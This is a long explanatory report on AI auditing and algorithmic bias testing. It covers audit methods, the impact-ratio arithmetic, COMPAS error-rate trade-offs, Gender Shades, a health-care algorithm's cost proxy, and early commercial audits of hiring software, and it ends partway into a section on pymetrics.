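# AI auditing and bias testing as a profession: the work, the skills and the job market

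## What AI auditors do and where the job came from

AI auditors systematically examine an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and report their judgement. An auditor might check whether software that ranks job applicants advances women at the same rate as men, or whether a company that trains powerful models keeps its published safety promises. University researchers and journalists did much of the early work in the 2010s. Commercial firms followed, partly because some governments began to require audits, and by 2026 outside testers were also examining the developers of the most capable models.

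### Terms that people use loosely

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for example by running 10,000 résumés through screening software and counting who gets through. An auditor may use evaluations as evidence, but also reads records and interviews staff, and then compares the findings with a standard.

Outsiders want assurance from an audit, meaning a formal statement by the auditor of how far they can rely on a claim about the system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for companies at the leading edge of AI. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them, while at the highest they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues judge that the best current practice reaches only the lowest level and that nobody can yet carry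 out audits at the top two.

Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm. A red team that finds none hasn't shown that the system is safe, because a better team might still break it.

In practice, people use these terms interchangeably. Bogen writes in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that "red-teaming" can mean either an open-ended search for unforeseen risks or a targeted investigation of one known line of attack. If a law requires red-teaming without specifying which kind, companies may choose whichever is cheaper. Researchers also apply the word "audit" to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, according to Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*. So when a vendor advertises an audited product, the buyer still has to ask who examined it and against what criteria.

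### Who does the auditing

A first-party auditor is on the developer's staff. A second-party auditor is a contractor working for the developer or the organisation that uses the system. A third-party auditor is independent of both.

Researchers disagree about how to classify outside auditors who are paid by the company they audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reserve "third-party" for people the audited company did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, count a paid auditor as independent if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, which is the normal arrangement in financial auditing. All six work for BABL AI, a firm that sells bias audits (audits that compare a system's results across groups such as sex and race),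 so they know the work firsthand but also have a stake in the answer.

Auditors who are more independent tend to have less access to the systems they audit. Staff auditors can see everything and catch faults before release, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that their results rarely reach anyone outside the organization. Outside auditors with no contract can publish freely, but they may be unable to tell whether the data available to them is accurate.

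### Auditing a résumé screener: scope and access

Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores each résumé from 0 to 1 and forwards those above a threshold to a recruiter. The employer hires an outside auditor to find out whether the tool disadvantages women.

The two sides first agree on scope and criteria: which version of the tool, which jobs, which threshold, and what the auditor will count as meeting the standard. The settings can affect the result. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition product, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored its recommended confidence threshold of 99%. The testers replied that they had used the product's default, 80%. Vecchione and colleagues argue from this episode that auditors should test systems as people actually use them.

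The criteria also have to define a good outcome for an applicant. Having a résumé forwarded may not be enough. Lam and colleagues describe a tool that displays candidates across several pages, where recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page, so an applicant on page six is unlikely to be contacted. Besides numerical tests, their checklist requires the company to have assessed the tool's risks and to have put someone in charge of bias who has enough power to change the product.

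The auditor next needs access to the system. With access only to outputs, often called black-box access, the auditor submits résumés and sees the resulting scores. Cen and Alur argue that every audit needs at least this much, because it yields evidence about the model that makes the decisions. Training data cannot substitute for it, because models trained on the same data may differ in accuracy and fairness. Testing outputs also does not require the vendor to reveal trade secrets, and the auditor can repeat the test after the vendor rebuilds the software.

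Auditors with access to a model's internals may also see the probabilities it assigns to possible answers before it outputs one, or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Cen and Alur compare this to being able to inspect every part of a car as well as crash-test it.

An auditor who has a model's weights still needs documents and access to staff to learn what the developers intended and which warnings they ignored. Around 2017, Facebook counted an emoji "reaction" five times as much as a "like" when ranking posts in its news feed. The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An outsider watching the feed could have noticed many angry posts, but would have needed access to the company's design decisions to find the fivefold weighting.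 Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of those decisions might have made Facebook justify the weighting or drop it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of leading AI developers to have all of this, including governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

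### The numbers, and what they settle

Once the company and the auditor have agreed on access, the auditor gathers data. Past records show how the tool treated real applicants, but many applicants never state their sex or race, and some groups may be too small to analyse. The auditor can instead write test résumés, but two auditors who write them differently can get different results. Either the auditor runs the tests, or the company runs them and the auditor checks the work, for instance by watching an employee redo the calculation. Lam and colleagues prefer that the company run the tests, because auditors who run their own end up checking their own work. They concede that an auditor who runs the tests is less likely to approve a company's claims without proper scrutiny.

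The central calculation is short. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool passes to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Say 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women:

- Men's selection rate: 50 / 100 = 0.50
- Women's selection rate: 40 / 100 = 0.40
- Women's impact ratio: 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

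Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantial difference in selection rates that disadvantages a group, intended or not. This tool's ratio is exactly 0.8. If it had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

A verdict that depends on one applicant calls for caution, partly because of sample size. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this wide about 15% of the time with 100 applicants in each group. With 1,000 in each group and the same ratio of 0.80, that would happen less than once in 100,000 tries. Because the same ratio is stronger evidence in a larger sample, auditors usually run a test of statistical significance alongside it.

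A low ratio also does not establish that anyone broke the law. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, and is meant to spot disparities that deserve a closer look. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that once a plaintiff shows in court that a selection procedure causes a disparate impact, the burden shifts to the employer to prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the tool favours people with a forklift licence, and more men than women hold one, an employer hiring forklift drivers has a good defence, but an employer hiring payroll clerks would struggle to find one. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the legal question to ask of any screening device is "does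 it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US law against job discrimination.

The Guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that their framework conflicts with Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The federal government's personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* explains that this has limited effect on private employers. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review. Rescission would remove employers' official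 method for proving that a test is job-related. In National Law Review's reading, the liability would remain because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue, so employers would still have reason to calculate the ratios.

### Report and follow-up

The auditor then writes a report stating which criteria the tool met, what the audit did not cover, and the auditor's overall opinion. The company may see a draft to correct factual errors. Confidentiality agreements keep many audits private. There is also no common scale for audit results. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, is a partial exception because it requires auditors to choose between "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative".

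Follow-up is the stage most easily skipped. The procedure Lam and colleagues recommend ends when the auditor issues a certificate. Yet the vendor may update the model the following month, or the employer may raise the threshold or start using the tool for a different kind of job, and any of these could change the impact ratio. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about a leading AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They would attach conditions to each finding so that it lapses automatically when an assumption behind it no longer holds. For the résumé screener, a sensible contract would require a new test after any change to the model, threshold or type of job, and a check that the vendor had fixed any problems the first audit found.

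### Paired testing

Much of this method is older than AI. In a paired test, two people who match as closely as possible except in one trait, such as race, ask about the same flat or job, and researchers compare how the landlord or employer treats them. US civic groups began working with researchers on studies of discrimination in the 1940s and 1950s, when few legal protections existed and publicity was the main way to fight it. In the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person audits across the country, which documented discrimination against Black renters and buyers and influenced federal policy.

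Live testers are expensive, and no two people match perfectly. An employer might respond to one tester's warmer manner, and the researcher would record it as race. Researchers therefore moved towards correspondence tests, which use matched written applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. The best-known example is by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four fictitious résumés each. Résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Treat callbacks as selections and the impact ratio is about 0.67, well under four-fifths. (Vecchione and colleagues describe the Black applicants as about 50% less likely to get a callback, which overstates the gap; the shortfall was about a third.)

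AI auditors learned from classic audit studies to change one thing and watch what a real decision-maker does, and to investigate without permission. These studies involve deceiving employers, but courts have accepted them as legal, according to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023).

AI auditing also inherited a weakness from studies of hiring discrimination. Of more than 100 such studies in one review that Vecchione and colleagues cite, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and the reviewers found substantial further discrimination after the callback. An audit of a résumé screener also misses discrimination at later stages, because a recruiter who receives a balanced shortlist can still interview only the men.

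### The audit of company accounts

The other half of the job comes from financial auditing. Investors and lenders cannot inspect a company's books themselves, so an independent professional gathers evidence, checks it against published standards and gives a formal opinion on whether the accounts are fair. The stages of the résumé-screener audit closely follow this pattern, as does the idea of assurance. A financial auditor's aim is to tell outsiders what they can rely on, rather than to expose discrimination as a paired tester does.

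AI auditors borrowed their procedure from financial auditing, but they lack the institutions that support it. Financial auditors work to binding standards. Several bodies have written criteria for AI audits, but Lam and colleagues found in 2024 that none had been widely adopted. Financial auditors also need formal training and a licence, while AI auditors have mostly learned on the job. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit listed companies, but AI auditors have had no equivalent overseer.

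These gaps encourage what accountants call opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to pass it. Lam and colleagues, who sell audits themselves, say that little or nothing stops AI auditors from making their audits easy to win clients, and that a firm that holds itself to stricter independence rules takes a business risk. Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting board, with the power to revoke accreditation. Several US proposals would go part of the way by licensing or certifying outside bodies, known as independent verification organisations, to audit AI developers.

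## How researchers learned to measure algorithmic bias, 2014 to 2019

In 1960 American Airlines launched a computerised booking system called SABRE, which travel agents later used to book flights on many airlines. The company's staff noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, so they wrote sorting rules that favoured American's own flights, even over shorter and cheaper ones. When Congress asked about this, the airline's president said the advantage was the reason it had built the system. In 1984 US regulators ruled that anyone who asked could see the criteria such systems used to rank flights.

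By 2014, search engines, video sites and online shops were ranking what they showed users by secret rules that no regulator had made them disclose. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed adapting the paired test, long used to detect discrimination by landlords and employers, to websites. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) describes the rich academic literature that followed.

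A single odd search result proves little, because two people who type the same words may see different pages. Researchers therefore need to run many planned searches. In 2013, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney did this and found that advertisements served by Google were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones.

### Five designs for outsiders

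The most obvious design is a code audit, in which researchers read the program. Companies rarely hand over their code, and publishing it can help spammers. Reddit made most of its code public but kept one part secret so that spambots couldn't rig its votes. Trusted experts could read the code in confidence, but Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would reveal much. A program is unlikely to contain a line that rejects applicants who aren't white, and discrimination may appear only when the program runs on a particular set of data. Code can also be hard to interpret, and expert programmers disagreed publicly about what Reddit's published ranking code did.

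Researchers can instead ask users what they saw, or ask them to share their searches and results. A user survey doesn't disturb the platform, but people misremember, and many won't discuss their health or income with a stranger. A survey also can't isolate a cause. If poorer users get worse search results, the reason might be their income, where they live or what they tend to search for.

Scraping doesn't rely on people's memories, which can be faulty. The researcher writes a program that sends a site thousands of requests and records the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* did this to count the 76,897 micro-genres into which Netflix sorted its films. Scraping was legally risky in the United States in 2014, because terms of service often forbade automated downloading and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. One of the paper's four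 authors had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal.

Sock puppets, which are fake accounts controlled by a program, come closest to a correspondence test. A researcher could create 1,000 accounts that differ only in apparent race and compare the job advertisements each one receives. Because the researcher assigns the trait, a difference in results is good evidence of the trait's effect. However, sock puppets carry the same legal risk as scraping, and enough fake accounts might change the behaviour of the system under study.

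Sandvig and colleagues preferred to recruit real people, paid or volunteer, to do what the fake accounts would do. As they read the law, a researcher might break it by running a program that imitates a person, but not by paying a person to do the same tasks. They found this distinction absurd. Lecturers at Penn HCI, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, have since taught all five designs.

Three of the best-known audits of the next five years relied on somewhat different kinds of access. Reporters used a public-records law to examine a crime-prediction score, two computer scientists tested face-analysis software through a connection open to any developer, and health researchers compared an algorithm's scores with patients' illnesses.

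### COMPAS and the choice of error

Many US courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. One of the most popular products in 2016 was COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, which turns answers to a questionnaire and other information into a score from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, tested it for racial bias.

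The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release at that stage. They then matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth. Names and dates in such records contain mistakes, so the reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in just under 4%.

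For the comparison that became famous, they asked whether police had arrested each person again within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", and the reporters counted everything above that as higher risk. The results for Black and white defendants were:

| Label and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
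| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

Auditors can calculate three rates from these counts:

- **False positive rate (FPR):** of the people with no new arrest, the share whom the tool had labelled higher risk. For Black defendants this was 805 / (990 + 805) = 45%, and for white defendants 349 / (1,139 + 349) = 23%.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** of the people with a new arrest, the share whom the tool had labelled low risk. This was 532 / (532 + 1,369) = 28% for Black defendants and 461 / (461 + 505) = 48% for white defendants.
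- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** of the people labelled higher risk, the share with a new arrest. This was 1,369 / (805 + 1,369) = 63% for Black defendants and 505 / (349 + 505) = 59% for white defendants.

ProPublica focused on the first two. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

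Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure. It argued that a label should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and that COMPAS did well by that standard because the PPVs were only four points apart. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed from ProPublica's data that the tool roughly satisfied this condition, which statisticians call predictive parity. ProPublica had compared FPRs, the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had flagged. The PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, which is closer to what a judge reading the score wants to know.

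Northpointe and other critics also complained that ProPublica had made the tool look less accurate by including people it had followed for less than two years. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it had included them only in an analysis that takes time into account. Critics also said the reporters had set the cut-off for "higher risk" too low. But Chouldechova still found large gaps in the error rates with a cut-off of 7, and when ProPublica counted only the "high" scores of 8 to 10, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

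Barenstein (2019) later made a stronger criticism in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, which identified an important mistake in the two-year data. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. This inflated the share of reoffenders and therefore the PPVs, but made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates.

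COMPAS also did badly by Northpointe's own standard when ProPublica compared men and women. Among people with a high-risk score, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, so the same label overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova proved that Northpointe could not have equalized the two groups' error rates while keeping its labels equally meaningful for both, as long as the groups reoffended at different rates and the tool made mistakes. The proof takes a few lines. For a group of N people, let p be the base rate, the share who go on to reoffend.

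1. Np people reoffend. The tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so it makes Np × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. A share PPV of all flags are correct and a share 1 − PPV are wrong. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which makes Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags in total.
3. N(1 − p) people do not reoffend. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of these people gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

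FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the second and third factors are identical for both. The first factor rises with the base rate, so the group that reoffends more must have the higher false positive rate.

Take two groups of 1,000 people and a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both. In the first group 500 people reoffend. The tool catches 300 of them, and since 60% of its flags are correct it must have flagged 500 people altogether, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 come from the 500 who did not reoffend, which makes an FPR of 40%. In the second group only 300 people reoffend. The tool catches 180 and wrongly flags 120 of the remaining 700, an FPR of about 17%. The formula gives the same answers:

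- Base rate 50%: (0.5/0.5) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.40
- Base rate 30%: (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 ≈ 0.17

A vendor can close this gap only by creating another. If it raises the second group's FPR to 40% and leaves the FNR unchanged, the tool wrongly flags 280 people in that group while still catching 180. The group's PPV falls to 39%, so a flag is much less likely to be correct there than in the first group. If the vendor instead lowers the first group's FPR to 17% and keeps the PPV at 0.6, the tool has to miss 74% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40% in the second group.

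In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, the formula shows that a hypothetical tool with the same PPV (0.6) and FNR (0.4) for both groups would have false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That gap is roughly three-quarters of the one ProPublica reported.

The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives everyone labeled high-risk one penalty and everyone else a lighter one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average penalty between the two races equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk label meant 12 months in jail and a low-risk label meant none, the COMPAS error rates would result in an average of 5.4 months in jail for Black defendants who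 would not have reoffended and 2.8 months for their white counterparts. This difference would arise even though the labels have similar predictive value for both races.

### Gender Shades and the choice of subgroups

ProPublica compared one trait at a time, which can hide a problem among people who share two traits. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed this with software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's.

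They first needed better test photographs. In one existing US government set, IJB-A, almost 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point medical scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. They preferred skin type to race because people of the same race can look very different, and because countries define races differently. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, with these error rates:

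| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Each figure is the share of a group's faces that the software got wrong. (The paper labels it "1 − PPV", which is a different quantity under the definitions above.)

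Separating the faces by sex alone would have shown a Microsoft error rate of 10.7% for women, hiding the gap between 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 20.8% for darker-skinned women. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of faces in the test set. If each group's error rate had stayed the same, IBM's software would have had an overall error rate of about 5% on the IJB-A mix instead of 12%. A vendor could have quoted the 5% in good faith, even though the software would still have failed on a third of darker-skinned women.

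To test whether sharper, better-posed European portraits could explain the results, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were consistent and covered a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors in this group were on darker-skinned women. The group included only 91 lighter-skinned people, so the evidence is a little weak. The comparison also doesn't prove that skin tone itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that face shape, or ways of presenting as male or female that were rare in the training data, could be part of the cause.

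### Did naming the vendors work?

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft had cut the gap between its best and worst groups from 20.8 points to 1.5, and Face++ had cut its gap from 33.7 to 3.6. IBM had only halved its gap, from 34.4 to 16.7.

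Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. Neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and these results don't show that being named in an audit makes a company improve. Better evidence for that effect is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates.

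IBM's own retest shows how much a vendor can influence the results it reports. The company claimed an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women when it replicated the audit, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the cases its software classified with at least 99% confidence. Amazon made a similar argument about confidence thresholds when the American Civil Liberties Union tested its face recognition.

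A vendor can also improve on the test without improving much elsewhere. The first paper had described the portraits in enough detail for a company to rebuild the set and tune its software to it. Guessing sex from a face is also a different task from recognising whose face it is, so an auditor who wants to know whether police software misidentifies people has to test identification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that many of them wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

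### The health-care algorithm and the choice of target

COMPAS and Gender Shades both raise the question of how to compare a tool's errors. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) asked whether the tool they studied was predicting the right thing. One of the four authors, Sendhil Mullainathan, had earlier co-written the study of callbacks to fictitious résumés.

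US health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The product in this study was typical of programs that affected millions of people. It gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors, who could consider them for the extra help. The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

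Among patients in the very-high-risk category, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The bias arose because the software's makers had it predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white one. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to receive the same score.

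Northpointe's preferred kind of test would probably have missed this bias. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the score meant the same thing for both groups when cost was the outcome. The researchers found the bias only because they also had data on the patients' health, and an auditor with only the scores and bills might have passed the product.

The same doubt applies to COMPAS. All the rates in the Broward County table use new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people who do the same things, some of the difference between the base rates of 51% and 39% reflects policing. A tool could then predict arrests accurately for both races and still exaggerate the danger from Black defendants. Neither ProPublica's data nor Northpointe's reply can show how large that effect is, because nobody has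 a record of the crimes that led to no arrest.

The health-care algorithm was fairly easy to repair. The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Together they built a trial version that predicted a combination of cost and chronic illness, and it removed more than 80% of the bias by one measure. The published study did not name the product or its maker. Publicity may have prompted the face-analysis vendors to fix their products, but this fix came from private cooperation.

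### How auditors choose a measure now

Since a tool usually can't satisfy every measure, an auditor has to choose one and defend the choice. The auditor can start by asking what happens to people with a high score. If they go to jail, the tool does the most harm to people it wrongly flags, so the false positive rate deserves the most weight. If they get extra medical care, the false negative rate matters more, because the people the tool misses don't get that care.

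In hiring, auditors mostly compare groups' selection rates. Chouldechova thought equal rates were hard to justify as a goal when predicting crime but well suited to employment, where the law may call for them. Selection rates are also easier to measure. An employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so an auditor usually can't calculate how many good candidates the tool turned away. An impact ratio, which compares selection rates, requires only a count of who applied and who got through in each group.

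Auditors used to be able to justify that choice by citing the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies are moving away from the guidelines behind the rule in 2026, so auditors may have to argue for the measure themselves. The same year, Burrows asked whether a screening device measures what the job requires, which is a useful question to add because selection rates don't show this. As in the health-care case, a tool that predicts which applicants past managers promoted may be predicting the managers' preferences, even if it selects evenly across groups.

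After choosing a measure, an auditor must still decide how much evidence to require. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. If the résumé screener has an impact ratio of exactly 0.8 among 200 applicants, chance alone could easily have produced the gap. An auditor who presumes the tool fair would therefore not fail it, while one who presumes it biased until the vendor proves otherwise would not pass it. Requiring stronger evidence before failing a tool protects vendors of fair tools but also lets more biased tools through.

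Auditors have their own reasons to prefer one measure over another. Mökander contrasts activist researchers, who try to expose injustice, with commercial auditors, whose work is meant to reassure. An auditor paid by the vendor may favor a measure the tool passes, while an activist may favor one it fails. Auditors can remove much of that temptation by recording the measure and their reasons for choosing it in the audit plan before any testing begins. Publishing the underlying counts, as ProPublica did, also lets people who prefer a different measure calculate it themselves.

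## The first commercial audits of hiring software, and what they missed

ProPublica's reporters and the Gender Shades researchers chose which systems to test, and no vendor paid them. Companies began to pay for audits in about 2018. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter set up teams to examine their own products, while consultancies sold reviews to other firms. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) describes O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) as one of "a growing handful" of these consultancies. Its founder, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, had written a well-known book about harmful algorithms.

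Makers of hiring software were early customers of AI auditors. They all advertised their products as unbiased, and employers had no easy way to check, according to *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, the Brookings think tank's comparison of two early audits. Employers also had reason to worry. In 2018, Reuters revealed that Amazon had quietly dropped a résumé tool it was building after staff found that it discriminated against women.

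### Auditing a product before launch

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google employees, describes an audit procedure for a company's own staff. Staff would audit the product before launch and, because no accepted outside standard existed, judge it against the company's own published AI principles.

The procedure has five stages. To illustrate them, Raji and colleagues invented a consultancy with two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

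1. Scoping: the auditors read the product proposal, confirm which principles apply, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They barely touch the system yet. The photo booth looks harmless at this point, but errors by the child-abuse tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger.
2. Mapping: they record who works on the product and how its parts fit together, and they interview the staff. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering technique for listing the ways a design could fail and what would follow. The photo booth now looks less harmless, because it might exclude autistic people or people from cultures where smiling for a camera is unusual.
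3. Artifact collection: they check that the developers have written the expected documents. These include a datasheet, which describes where the data came from, and a model card, which describes the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. The photo booth's datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. Testing: they feed the system inputs chosen to trigger the failures on their list, then rate each risk by how likely and how severe it is.
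5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers, and file the records so that someone else can later reconstruct the decisions. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and let customers opt in. It might cancel the child-abuse tool.

The paper is a good guide to documenting an audit but gives little help in deciding whether a system passes. Engineers will ask how close two groups' error rates must be, and Raji and colleagues offer only the hope that the field will develop tolerable-risk thresholds like those in safety engineering. They also don't cover how a company should choose which products to audit. Because both clients are invented, the examples can't show that the procedure catches faults that ordinary testing would miss. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest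 with the product team, and warn that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation.

### HireVue buys an audit

HireVue sold employers, including Walmart and Goldman Sachs, a service for recorded video interviews, with software that could score the candidates. In 2019 AI researchers called its analysis of candidates' faces "digital snake oil", as HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) recounts. The privacy group EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. HireVue then hired ORCAA.

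ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the software's ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. The software scored candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability and dependability, based on their recorded answers and their play in psychometric games. The top-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the software rejected those at the bottom, and a person reviewed the rest.

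ORCAA calls its HireVue audit "an extended conversation". In April and May 2020 its staff read HireVue's documents and spoke to HireVue's teams, a client, an AI fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates about how the product could fail them. They arranged the answers in a grid of people and concerns, picked out the most serious concerns, and agreed a list of fixes with HireVue.

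This can turn up problems that a calculation of impact ratios would miss. HireVue's software sent about 5% of videos to human reviewers because they contained too little to score. The audit prompted the company to look into these cases, and it found that minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers such as "I don't know." HireVue began scoring the short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often each group went to human review. But the report doesn't cover whether those candidates did any better afterwards, and an algorithm may score "I don't know" lower than a person would.

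ORCAA's audit report describes how HireVue tested for adverse impact but gives no impact ratio for any real assessment. According to Brookings, ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data or directly evaluate its models. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's word that the repairs were under way. The audit did not cover custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as a client's sales figures or performance reviews.

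ORCAA did check whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. But if the reviewers were biased, software that copied them would still pass. The health-care algorithm had a similar fault. It predicted cost accurately, but cost was the wrong target.

The main finding of ORCAA's report was that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue (2021) quoted this in a January press release and called the audited product "a representative use case", but ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. According to Brookings, anyone who wanted to read the report first had to accept a nondisclosure agreement.

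In the same press release, HireVue announced that it had stopped building facial analysis into new assessments because improvements in language analysis had made it unnecessary. EPIC (2021) objected that the company would still analyse speech, intonation and behaviour, which carried similar risks of discrimination.

### pymetrics shows its code

A startup called pymetrics screened applicants with games instead of interviews. An employer had 50 to 100 of its best staff play twelve short games measuring traits such as appetite for risk. The software learned what distinguished them from other players and recommended applicants who played similarly.

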